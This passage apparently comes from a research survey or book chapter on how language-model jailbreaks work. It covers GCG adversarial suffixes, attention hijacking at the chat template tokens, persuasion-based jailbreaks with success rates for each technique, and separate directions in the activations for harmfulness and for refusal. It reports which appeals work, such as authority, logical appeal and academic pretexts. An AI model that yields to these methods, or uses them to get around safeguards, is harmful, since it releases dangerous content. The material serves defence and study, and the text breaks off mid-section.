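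Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, and they don't regard their results as contradicting the earlier ones. They used a more varied set of requests and a stricter test of success than the 2023 experiments, which relied on matching strings of text. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, show how much string matching can overstate success. On a very small Qwen model, GCG succeeded on 93.3% of requests when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but on 62.6% when GPT-4o judged whether the reply was harmful. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rate on the larger GPT-OSS-20B was 4.0%.

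Transfer to more recent commercial models looks weak. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. They surrounded such instructions with strings that GCG had optimised on a small Qwen model. The strings that worked on that model succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The high success rates reported in 2023 therefore can't be assumed to hold for newer models, although injection is a different task from jailbreaking, and a search run directly against the newer models might still find strings that work.

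Universality within a single model has held up better, though it varies greatly between suffixes. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 suffixes for each of four small models, optimising each suffix for one request. Some failed on that request but worked on others. How strongly a suffix pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction predicted its success far better than how similar in meaning a new request was to the original, which explained less than 5% of the variation. This suggests that a suffix's effect depends little on the subject of the request it was optimised for.

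### Two searches against a frozen victim

Like adversarial policy training, GCG searches for an attack against a fixed victim, and it can succeed before anyone knows what the weakness is. It needs more access than the robot and Go attacks did, because calculating gradients requires the weights. But the gradients may matter less than the method's name implies. When Hofer and colleagues chose the proposed replacement tokens at random and kept the rest of the search the same, it succeeded in about 33% of attempts, compared with about 25% with gradients. They tested this only on prompt injection, with one small model and two of their four sets of tasks, but they cite a similar finding for jailbreaks. A search without gradients still needs the victim's output probabilities to calculate the loss, so it requires access close to what the Go attacker had to KataGo's network.

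A suffix is a fixed string that the attacker adds to the request before taking no further part in the exchange. An adversarial policy instead chooses each move after seeing the victim's last one. The cyclic attack depends on adapting in this way, because a list of moves fixed in advance would soon stop making sense against KataGo's replies. A suffix can stay fixed because it only has to affect the first few tokens of the reply, after which the model's own text leads it to continue the answer.

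The two searches also reward different things. The adversarial policies earned their reward by winning, so a policy that confused its victim without beating it gained nothing. GCG rewards an agreeable opening, which is a proxy for the harmful answer. A model can agree in its first sentence and refuse in its second, and the loss would still be low. GCG could therefore find strings that make the model say a few agreeable words and do nothing more.

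### The last tokens before the reply

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested that idea by tracing how a suffix influences the reply. They worked mainly with Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They ran GCG on 300 requests, one at a time, and added strings from intermediate stages of the search to make 1,200 suffixes. They combined these with 741 harmful requests to produce nearly 900,000 prompts. A trained classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted an attack as successful if it scored at least 0.65. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%, although GCG had optimised each for only one request.

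The experiments depend on template tokens, the same few tokens that a chatbot's software adds after every user message to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The model computes the first word of its reply at the last of these tokens, so anything that influences that word has to reach this position.

Language models of this type keep a separate set of activations for every token, and only attention moves information between them. At each layer, the model assigns weights to the tokens before a given token and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to that token's activations. Researchers can therefore stop information from passing from some tokens to others by setting the corresponding weights to zero, without changing the rest of the network.

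Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later group of tokens at a time, in every layer. When they blocked attention to the template tokens, nearly all the attacks failed and the model refused. Blocking attention to the words of the reply made the attacks fail only occasionally.

The blocked route appears to do more than supply the first word of agreement. When the researchers supplied that word themselves and blocked the route, the attacks still failed almost every time. When they supplied the whole agreeable opening, blocking the route still stopped, for most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks that otherwise worked. In a separate comparison with the opening supplied, adding a GCG suffix produced more harmful answers than adding a meaningless one. The GCG suffixes therefore also affect what comes after the opening, although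 the search that found them rewarded only the opening.

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. They made 300 pairs of attacks, each pair combining one harmful request with two suffixes, one that had succeeded and one that had failed. They reran the failed prompt, but replaced the attention output at the template tokens with the values recorded during the successful attack. Most of the failures became successes, even though the prompt still contained the failed suffix. Extending the replacement a few tokens into the reply made slightly more of them succeed. Since both prompts made the same request, the difference must come from the suffix. The route through the template tokens is therefore almost always necessary for these attacks, and restoring what it carries is enough in most cases.

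### How much of the signal comes from the suffix

Blocking a route shows that it matters, but not how a successful suffix uses it. For this, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the output of attention at the last template token. Let y_i be the vector that attention brings from token i in a given layer, and let Y be the sum of these vectors over all the tokens. The dominance score of a part T of the prompt, such as the suffix, is

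D(T) = (sum of y_i for the tokens in T) · Y / ‖Y‖²

The score is the share of the total, Y, that comes from T, measured along the direction of Y. The shares of all the parts add up to 1. In an invented example where the vectors have two numbers instead of thousands, Y is (4, 2), so ‖Y‖² = 4² + 2² = 20.

| Part of the prompt | Contribution | Contribution · Y | Dominance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (3, 2) | 12 + 4 = 16 | 0.80 |
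| Harmful request | (1, −1) | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.10 |
| Everything else | (0, 1) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0.10 |
| Total | (4, 2) | 20 | 1.00 |

With a harmless suffix, the same request might contribute (1, 3) to a total of (2, 4), for a score of 14/20 = 0.70.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the scores of six kinds of suffix on 30 harmful requests. They tested 100 GCG suffixes, random characters or words, irrelevant facts, instructions about style, forceful demands for a harmless opening, and a handwritten jailbreak that forcefully demanded compliance. Averaged over the upper half of the network's layers, the GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other kinds, including the handwritten jailbreak. As the suffix's share grew, the request's influence faded. In one example, the request's share began to shrink after about the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated after about the fifteenth.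 The researchers call this "hijacking".

The handwritten jailbreak is the closest in this comparison to a persuasive one, but it contains orders without reasons. These results therefore don't show how a prompt containing arguments or claims of authority would score.

Suffixes with higher dominance scores also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and the dominance score in layer 20 was 0.55, and a smaller test on a Qwen model gave 0.62 in layer 21. The relationship held even among attacks that ended in refusal, so it isn't just a result of successful attacks having higher scores. But a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank, and some suffixes that dominated the last template token had little success.

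The model may still represent the request as harmful even when the request's share is small. The score covers only one position, and *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that attack text can suppress one group of attention components while another safety-related group stays active. The score also measures how much the suffix contributes but not what that contribution represents, so two suffixes with equal scores could push the model in quite different directions.

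The pattern of attention may also differ when the optimised tokens come first. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five open models with the optimised string placed before the request. Neither position was consistently better. In successful attacks with the string in front, most of the attention stayed on the request in most layers. They measured attention from the opening words of the reply, not from the template tokens, so their finding doesn't directly contradict the earlier one. But it suggests that a suffix may dominate at the template tokens partly because it sits just before them, and that the account may not apply to optimised strings in general.

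### Weakening the effect

If dominance at the template tokens causes the jailbreak, reducing that dominance should restore refusals. Ben-Tov and colleagues built a defence on this principle. A defender doesn't know whether a message contains a suffix, or where it is, so the method considers attention from the user's whole message. It finds the strongest 1% of the connections from that message to the template tokens and reduces them to a tenth of their strength.

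They tested it on 1,500 attack prompts for each of three models, chosen so that 60% of the attacks would succeed without the defence.

| Victim | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% |

The defence only slightly reduced performance in ordinary use. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by about one percentage point or less, and scores for helpfulness on harmless instructions fell by at most about two. Attack success dropped by more than half on every model, so the strongest connections evidently account for much of the suffixes' effect. However, the test used existing suffixes. A search that took the defence into account might find new ones that still work, just as new adversaries trained against the humanoid runner beat it after it had learned to beat an earlier one.

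All three models are small by current standards. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran the blocking and replacement experiments only on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and every optimised suffix came from GCG. Their results explain how one family of attacks works on a vulnerable model. It is unknown whether large commercial models, on which such suffixes now rarely work, would fail in the same way.

### Blocked attention and the blinded robot

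The blocking experiment resembles the masking test on the humanoid runner, in which the fallen blocker almost never won once the runner couldn't see its movements. In both cases, the suffix or the blocker was still present, but the researchers kept information about it from reaching the victim's decision. The victim then went back to what it had been trained to do, which was to run past the blocker or refuse the request.

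The two experiments answer different questions, though. The mask ruled out physical obstruction, but a suffix can affect a language model only by entering its calculations. Removing its influence completely would therefore leave a bare request, which the model would refuse as usual. Ben-Tov and colleagues' result is surprising because the important route is so narrow. They left the suffix in the input, and the words of the reply could still attend to it, but blocking its path to a handful of tokens with no content of their own defeated the attack.

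The mask changed the runner's observations but not its network, so it did not indicate where in the network the error arose. The robot experiments also did not test the effect of replacing activations, which turned failed jailbreaks into successful ones in the language model. We know which path inside Gemma2 carries a suffix's effect, but we do not yet know the corresponding path inside the runner.

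A user's request makes complete sense without the GCG suffix, so blocking the suffix removes nothing the request depends on, whereas blinding the runner also removed information it needs against ordinary opponents. The experiment is possible because the suffix and the request are separate. It would be hard to reproduce with a persuasive jailbreak, where the argument and the request often share the same sentences.

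## How persuasive prompts make a language model comply

A persuasive jailbreak usually rewrites the whole request. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, generated tens of thousands of such prompts and compared them with GCG. The models they attacked date from 2023, so the success rates are out of date, but later studies still use the paper's catalogue of persuasion techniques.

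### Three ways of treating a model

Zeng and colleagues sort jailbreaks by how they treat the model. GCG treats it as an algorithm, so the input need not make sense to a person. Other attacks treat it as an instruction follower, for instance by telling it to play a character or continue a fictional scene. Persuasive prompts treat it as a communicator that a speaker might persuade with reasons, flattery or an appeal to shared values.

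This scheme describes the attacker's assumptions. A prompt written to persuade may work for some other reason, so its success doesn't show that the model weighed the argument.

For the third approach, the researchers collected 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, communication studies, sociology and marketing, and grouped them into 13 broad strategies by their count. Logical appeal uses reasoning to make a request look sensible. Authority endorsement cites an institution or official body. Misrepresentation means lying about who is asking or why. The list also includes emotional appeals, favours, time pressure, threats and rumours.

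Some techniques on the list, such as compliments and priming, don't give a reason. Priming places cues early in a message to influence how the reader interprets the rest. A "persuasive" jailbreak can therefore succeed without giving the model any reason to comply.

### 33,600 prompts against GPT-3.5

Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to rewrite harmful requests using a named technique. They had GPT-4 generate three requests for each of 14 categories of harm, and the rewriting model then produced 20 versions of each request with each technique:

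14 × 3 × 40 × 20 = 33,600 prompts

They sent all of these to GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then rated each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. This test is much stricter than checking for stock refusal phrases, since a vague or partial answer fails it.

GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests but answered many of the rewritten ones. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats generally worked poorly. Requests about fraud and illegal activity succeeded most often, and requests for hateful or violent content succeeded less often. The best technique also depended on the subject. Logical appeal worked well for unlicensed legal advice but less well for political campaigning, where an appeal to negative emotions worked better.

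The ranking is less clear-cut than the labels suggest, because each label records the technique the researchers asked the rewriting model to use. In a quality check, about 93% of the prompts used the intended technique, but a prompt can use several at once. The paper's own examples of logical appeal include assurances that the information is for academic purposes, which is a claim about the asker as well as an argument. That claim may account for part of logical appeal's success.

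Rewriting a prompt can also change what it asks for. One published example replaces a request for instructions with a request for a general account of the underlying chemistry. GPT-4 judged the replies against the original request, so a harmless overview should not have scored a 5. But the target model may have started to answer because the new request looked milder, rather than because of the persuasive appeal. Only controlled studies of single appeals can separate the two effects.

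Zeng and colleagues suspect that models respond to persuasion because their training text contains a lot of it. They note that the word "persuasion" occurs more than 1.5 million times in one widely used collection. People do often write about persuasion, then, but this is only weak evidence that a model has learned to yield to it. The researchers also did not test the prompts on people, so we don't know whether a competent person would have been fooled by them.

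### The comparison with GCG

For the comparison, the researchers retrained the rewriting model on 230 prompts that had succeeded against GPT-3.5, then used it to rewrite 50 harmful requests from Zou and colleagues' collection. The attack success rate here is the share of those requests that got at least one reply scored 5 in three trials.

| Victim (2023) | Persuasive prompts | GCG |
|---|---|---|
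| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 68% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 4% |

After ten trials, the persuasive prompts had succeeded on 92% of requests with Llama 2, 94% with GPT-3.5 and 92% with GPT-4.

A trial means something different in each column. In one trial of the persuasive attack, the researchers try the 40 techniques one at a time, each in a new conversation, until one succeeds. Three trials therefore allow up to 120 prompts per request. For GCG, they ran the search three times to get three suffixes, so they tested each request with only a handful of different attacks.

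Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a formula that shows how much this can matter. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, at least one of three attempts succeeds about 3% of the time, and at least one of 120 succeeds about 70% of the time. Prompts that worked only once in a hundred tries could therefore produce a figure like the 68% for Llama 2. The true rate per prompt was probably higher, because real attempts aren't independent and some requests are harder than others. Still, we can't tell from the table how much of the lead over GCG came from better prompts and how much from more prompts. Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to misclassify a harmless reply as harmful.

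Repeating a harmful request can make a model comply without any persuasion. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 50 plain harmful requests, each repeated 100 times unchanged. A Qwen3 model acting as judge found a successful reply for half of the requests. All 50 succeeded when a reply only had to avoid stock refusal phrases, although some of the replies were incoherent or irrelevant. Zeng and colleagues did not include a plain request repeated 120 times in their comparison, so some of the success they attribute to persuasion on Llama 2 may come from repetition.

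The comparison also favoured GCG in some ways, since its suffix search had access to the weights of open models and used much more computation. But the researchers optimised the suffixes on Vicuna and Llama 2, then tried them unchanged on the closed models. GCG's 0% on GPT-4 therefore measures transfer and is weak evidence of what a search directly against GPT-4 would find. Zeng and colleagues think OpenAI had probably added safeguards after GCG was published. The persuasive attack also transferred between models, since the rewriter had learned from successes against GPT-3.5. Unlike the suffixes, however, it had dozens of fresh attempts at each new model.

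Trying persuasion techniques until one works is a search against a fixed victim. It is weaker than GCG's search because a refusal, unlike GCG's loss, doesn't show how close the prompt came to succeeding, and the next technique on the list doesn't depend on the last result. Retraining the rewriter on successful prompts adds a second stage of search, which keeps whatever worked whether or not anyone knows why. A prompt can therefore contain a readable argument that was found by search rather than by reasoning.

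### When the judge decides the winner

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 2, Vicuna and the newer Qwen3-8B, with 50 requests for each. They allowed five persuasive prompts per request and one GCG reply, so the numbers of attempts still differed, but by much less than before. They then judged the results in three ways. Adding up their results for the three models gives these totals out of 150:

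| Test of success | Persuasive prompts | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase | 93 (62%) | 99 (66%) |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 10 (7%) | 32 (21%) |
| Qwen3 judge with written criteria | 79 (53%) | 40 (27%) |

GCG did better than persuasion on the first two tests and worse on the third. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels to show which judge was right. Under the Qwen3 judge, persuasion had a 22% success rate on Llama 2 and GCG had 18%, a difference of two requests. Zeng and colleagues reported a much wider gap on the same model, 68% to 16%, using many more prompts.

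A study with human attackers also doesn't clearly show whether persuasion or optimised strings work better. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), 48 students attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. They succeeded in 36 of the 250 dialogues that used persuasion (14.4%), 12 of the 51 that relied on ready-made optimised strings (23.5%), and 7 of the 110 that used no technique (6.4%). With only 51 dialogues in the optimised group, the difference between it and persuasion could easily be chance. Many dialogues also mixed several techniques, and the tasks ranged from eliciting harmful information to making the model reveal a hidden word.

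### Why GPT-4 gave way sooner than GPT-3.5

In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 was more vulnerable than the less capable GPT-3.5 after one trial and after three, but by the tenth trial GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a more capable and helpful model understands persuasion better and therefore responds to it more. If so, persuasive jailbreaks would differ from most earlier attacks, which tended to work better on smaller models.

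The evidence for this is weak. After three trials, the gap between 88% and 86% amounts to one request out of 50. The strict scoring may also have made GPT-4 look easier to persuade than it is. A weaker model can comply but give a vague answer that scores 4, while a stronger model that complies just as readily gives a detailed answer that scores 5. A long, roundabout prompt may also leave a weaker model unsure what the attacker wants. In both cases, the attack would work better on the more capable model even if that model were no easier to persuade.

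The two models may also have had different safety training. Claude 2 was much more capable than the small Llama 2 model, yet none of the persuasive prompts worked on it. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Claude 2 may have resisted because Anthropic had trained its models partly on feedback from an AI system. They did not test that explanation, but the result shows that greater capability doesn't by itself make a model easy to persuade.

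### A warning about persuasion that also stops suffixes

One of the defences that Zeng and colleagues tried bears on whether suffixes and persuasive prompts work in the same way. It tells the model, in standing instructions placed before the user's message, that it is not easily persuaded. On GPT-3.5, this cut the success rate of persuasive prompts from 94% to 12% and that of GCG suffixes from 86% to 0%. On GPT-4, persuasive prompts still succeeded on 38% of requests with the instructions in place.

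In the second defence, another model first reduces the user's message to its core request. When this model was fine-tuned on persuasive prompts, the success rate of such prompts fell to between 2% and 4% on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that of GCG fell to 8% or less. But the defence also lowered GPT-4's score on a test of general helpfulness from 8.97 to 6.65, whereas the warning lowered it only to 8.85.

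The researchers propose that all jailbreaks may be forms of persuasion, because defences designed against persuasive prompts also stopped adversarial suffixes. On this view, a string that looks like gibberish to people could be a persuasive message to the model.

There are simpler explanations for both results. A model asked for the core of a message will drop a meaningless string because it isn't part of the request, whatever its effect on the victim model. Extra instructions may stop a suffix from working because it was optimised for different surrounding text, and they may also make a model more cautious in general. Testing a warning unrelated to persuasion would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers didn't include one. Ben-Tov and colleagues' attention measurements also count somewhat against a single mechanism, although the handwritten jailbreak they compared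 with GCG suffixes contained orders but no reasons.

### Persuasion on newer models

Persuasive prompts still work well on small open models. Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026), in *IndicSafeEval*, rewrote 300 harmful questions with six of the techniques from the 2024 catalogue and translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. They compared the rewritten questions with the plain ones on three models, sending each prompt only once so that unequal numbers of attempts couldn't skew the results. Persuasion raised the success rate by an average of 39.1 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 31.6 points on Gemma3-4B. The gain on Llama-3.1-8B was only 11.0 points because that model already answered many of the plain questions in these languages.

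The larger Llama-3.3-70B complied with 46.8% of the persuasive prompts about physical harm, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini complied with 46.1%. These figures aren't comparable with the 2024 ones, because Mondal and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a success. Human raters judged 67% of a sample of the replies successful, compared with 73% for the automated judge.

Several newer commercial systems are much more resistant. *The Trojan Knowledge* (2025) used five of the persuasion techniques as baselines, and all performed poorly against models with strong safeguards. When the prompts used misrepresentation, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 98% to 100% of them across two collections, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 75% to 84%. But a simple pretext can still work on a strong model. In *ADVERSA* (2026), presenting a request as academic research succeeded on the first turn against both Claude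 Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test had only five conversations per model, which is too few to estimate how often such failures happen.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives better estimates for three recent Anthropic models, from a much larger test of 7,826 harmful requests. Another model wrote one persuasive version of each request, which could use role-play, hypothetical scenarios, and appeals to authority. Franco also ran a tree search, in which an attacking model repeatedly rewrites its prompts based on the victim's replies. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies rated it successful.

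| Victim | One persuasive prompt | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 8.75% |

These models differ far more in their vulnerability to persuasion than to tree search, and the contrast is even clearer if we count only the prompts that received a reply. Among those, persuasion succeeded 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% of the time, while tree search succeeded 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1% of the time. A model can apparently become good at resisting a single persuasive message and remain about as vulnerable as before to an attacker who adapts.

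Fable 5.1 resisted persuasion less well than the older Fable 5, so resistance doesn't necessarily improve from one version to the next. Persuasion succeeded on 45.6% of Fable 5.1's requests about psychological manipulation, about six times the model's overall rate.

The newer attacking model that Franco used against Fable 5.1 may have written better prompts. That probably doesn't explain the whole rise in success, because the tree search also used a newer attacker, and success with that method rose much less among the prompts that received a reply. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, so the sevenfold difference between them is firmer evidence that models differ in how well they resist persuasion. The study did not test optimised suffixes, so it can't show which kind of jailbreak works better on these models.

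### Which appeals work on which models

Appeals to authority and logic worked well again in Mondal and colleagues' experiment. Averaged over five open models and the four Indian languages, authority endorsement succeeded 70.5% of the time and logical appeal 69.1%. The weakest of the six techniques, an appeal to what the reader presumably already believes, succeeded 57.3% of the time. Success rates differed less between the techniques than between some of the models.

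The ranking of techniques varied by model. Authority endorsement was the most effective on Qwen3-8B, misrepresentation on Gemma3-4B and logical appeal on Nanda, a 10-billion-parameter model built for Hindi. The ranking also changed with the English versions of the prompts, where misrepresentation came first and authority endorsement fell to fifth.

Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, set out to find such differences. They rewrote 520 harmful requests using the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of influence, which include scarcity, authority and unity (a sense of shared identity). On Llama 2, at least one of the seven versions succeeded for 27.7% of requests, compared with 1.5% for a single plain request and 4.4% for GCG. On DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 66.0% for persuasion, 21.4% for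 the plain request and 22.7% for GCG. Persuasion again benefited from having seven attempts, but a single logical appeal from Zeng and colleagues' catalogue did better than all seven principles together on four of the six models.

The researchers compared the principles by scoring how much harmful information each one drew from each model. Scarcity scored highest on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, authority on Gemma 3 and Phi-4, and unity on DeepSeek-R1. They call each model's ranking of the principles its persuasive fingerprint, by analogy with how people differ in what persuades them.

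It is less certain that a fingerprint belongs to the model. Authority came last of the seven principles on Llama 3, but in Mondal and colleagues' experiment it was narrowly the best of six techniques on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different rewriting models and languages, and they defined authority differently. Cialdini's principle concerns a sense of duty towards people in charge, while authority endorsement cites a respected source in support of a request. The rankings may therefore depend on how the rewriting model wrote the appeals as well as on which appeals work on the target model.

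An attacker can exploit these differences without explaining them. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) found that models built for step-by-step reasoning can plan and carry out persuasion over several turns on their own. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a persuader by reinforcement learning against frozen victim models, just as researchers had trained the robot and Go adversaries. It found that the appeals that worked differed among four open models.

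## What the model registers as harmful under each attack

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to register the harm, or it may have registered it and answered anyway. The reply rarely shows which happened, because the harmful text can be the same either way. Researchers have therefore looked for the difference in the activations the model computes before and during its reply.

### Two directions and an invented example

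A direction is the difference between the average activations for two groups of requests. It depends on the token at which researchers measure the activations, because activations at different positions can represent different things.

Suppose that activations consist of two numbers instead of thousands. At the last token of the user's message, harmful requests average (5, 4) and harmless ones (1, 1). At the last template token, just before the reply, requests the model refuses average (4, 1) and requests it answers average (1, 5). The two directions are

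d_harm = (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3)

d_refusal = (4, 1) − (1, 5) = (3, −4)

Both directions have length 5. A message whose last token has activations (5, 3) has a harmfulness projection of (5 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 5 = 5.8. The average harmful request has a projection of 6.4 and the average harmless one 1.4, so we can count a message as registering as harmful if its projection is above the midpoint, 3.9. The midpoint for refusal is −0.9.

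| Prompt | Harmfulness projection | Refusal projection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 6.4 | 1.6 | Refusal |
| Same request with a suffix | 5.8 | −2.6 | Answer |
| Persuasive version | 2.0 | −3.6 | Answer |

This imaginary model registers the request as harmful when the suffix is added but answers anyway, whereas it registers the persuasive version as harmless. Someone who measured only the refusal projection would conclude that the two jailbreaks worked the same way.

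### The refusal direction and one suffix

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and at each template token after the user's message. They kept the resulting candidate direction that best prevented refusals when erased and best caused them when added, without changing much else.

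Erasing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

These experiments show that the direction affects refusal, but they don't show what it represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect harm, refusal or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. In the reply about yoga, the model may have registered yoga as dangerous, or it may have produced the kind of reason that usually accompanies a refusal.

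They then tested one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the activations matched the refusal direction closely for the plain requests and for those with a random suffix. Extra text alone therefore didn't remove the refusal signal. With the adversarial suffix, the match was as weak as for harmless requests, and the attention components that contributed most to the signal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This shift is in line with the attention dominance Ben-Tov and colleagues later measured.

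This result comes from one suffix on one small model. Arditi and colleagues also note that the earlier paper *Representation Engineering* (2023) found that suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. The two results conflict if harmfulness and refusal are the same signal, but both can be true if they are separate signals.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct without the template tokens that normally follow the user's message. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% on Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2. The models still had the entire request, so the template tokens evidently help produce the refusal.

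The researchers then compared the activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last template token. They needed cases in which harm and refusal come apart, so they collected harmful requests that the models answered and harmless requests that they refused. Many of the latter used a word such as "kill" in a harmless sense. They gave each request a score at each layer:

s(h) = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

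Here h is the request's activations, and the two μ's are the average activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones. The cosine, cos, measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it equals 1 when the directions match exactly. A positive score means the request is closer to the harmful average.

At the last token of the message, the average score reflected whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests scored as harmful even when the model answered them, and harmless ones scored as harmless even when it refused. At the last template token, the average score reflected whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring tokens, but only the scores at the last token of the message correctly separated the harmful requests the model answered from the harmless ones it refused in all three models.

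To test whether these signals affect behaviour, they added each direction to the activations for harmless requests. On Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time, and adding the refusal direction did so up to 100% of the time. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models. This experiment could not separate the two signals, because both can lead to a refusal.

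They therefore designed a test in which more harm should produce a more agreeable reply. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The table gives Qwen2's typical answers before and after they altered its activations.

| Request | Change to the activations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness | No | Certainly |
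| Harmless | Add refusal | No | No |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal | No | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal | Certainly | Certainly |

In the third row, subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless request tended to make the model say "Certainly", as if the direction controlled whether it agreed or declined, whatever the question was. If the direction represented harm, subtracting it should have made "No" even more likely.

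The comparison is not perfectly balanced, because Zhao and colleagues changed the harmfulness signal only in the tokens before the question but changed the refusal signal throughout the input, since changing it in the request alone had almost no effect. They also had to word the question differently for different models, since small models sometimes answered the original request instead. However, the results for Llama 3 were consistent, and the two directions had opposite effects on the same question, which is much stronger evidence of separate signals than the scores alone.

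### Suffixes mostly leave the harm signal in place

Zhao and colleagues next measured both signals during three kinds of jailbreak: GCG suffixes, persuasive prompts made with Zeng and colleagues' method, and ready-made templates into which an attacker inserts a request. The suffixes and templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, but the model often still registered the request as harmful. Some persuasive prompts made the model register the request as harmless.

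They also used the harmfulness score as a detector, computing the harmful average from a slightly broader sample of harmful requests. The table shows how often requests that a model answered still registered as harmful. The last column covers harmful requests that the model answered without a jailbreak.

| Victim | GCG suffix | Persuasive prompt | Template | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 93.9% |
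| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 54.6% |

The models usually registered the harm in prompts with adversarial suffixes and complied anyway. Most successful persuasive prompts registered as harmless on Llama 2, but most still registered as harmful on Llama 3 and Qwen2. On those two models, then, persuasion doesn't usually work by hiding the harm. On Qwen2, the templates hid it more often than persuasion did.

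The column for plain requests is another reason for caution, because on Llama 3 and Qwen2 these requests registered as harmful less often than the persuasive prompts. The two sets of prompts came from different collections and covered different subjects, so their rates aren't directly comparable. But the plain requests show that a harm score can be low without any persuasion.

The prompts' wording may explain part of the contrast between suffixes and persuasion. A suffix leaves the original request intact, so the prompt still contains the kind of sentence used to compute the harmful average, whereas a persuasive version replaces that sentence. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, flagged at least 97.8% of the successful suffix prompts on each victim but only 0% to 17.8% of the persuasive ones. Most of these persuasive prompts therefore registered as harmless in another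 model too, perhaps because they disguised the request or asked for something milder.

### Harm signals that return during the answer

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the two signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested three kinds of attack: persona prompts, which tell the model to play a character that ignores its usual rules; PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request; and CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code. They measured the signals before the reply and also computed new directions from the first 32 tokens of harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals. The table summarises the results for a late layer of Llama.

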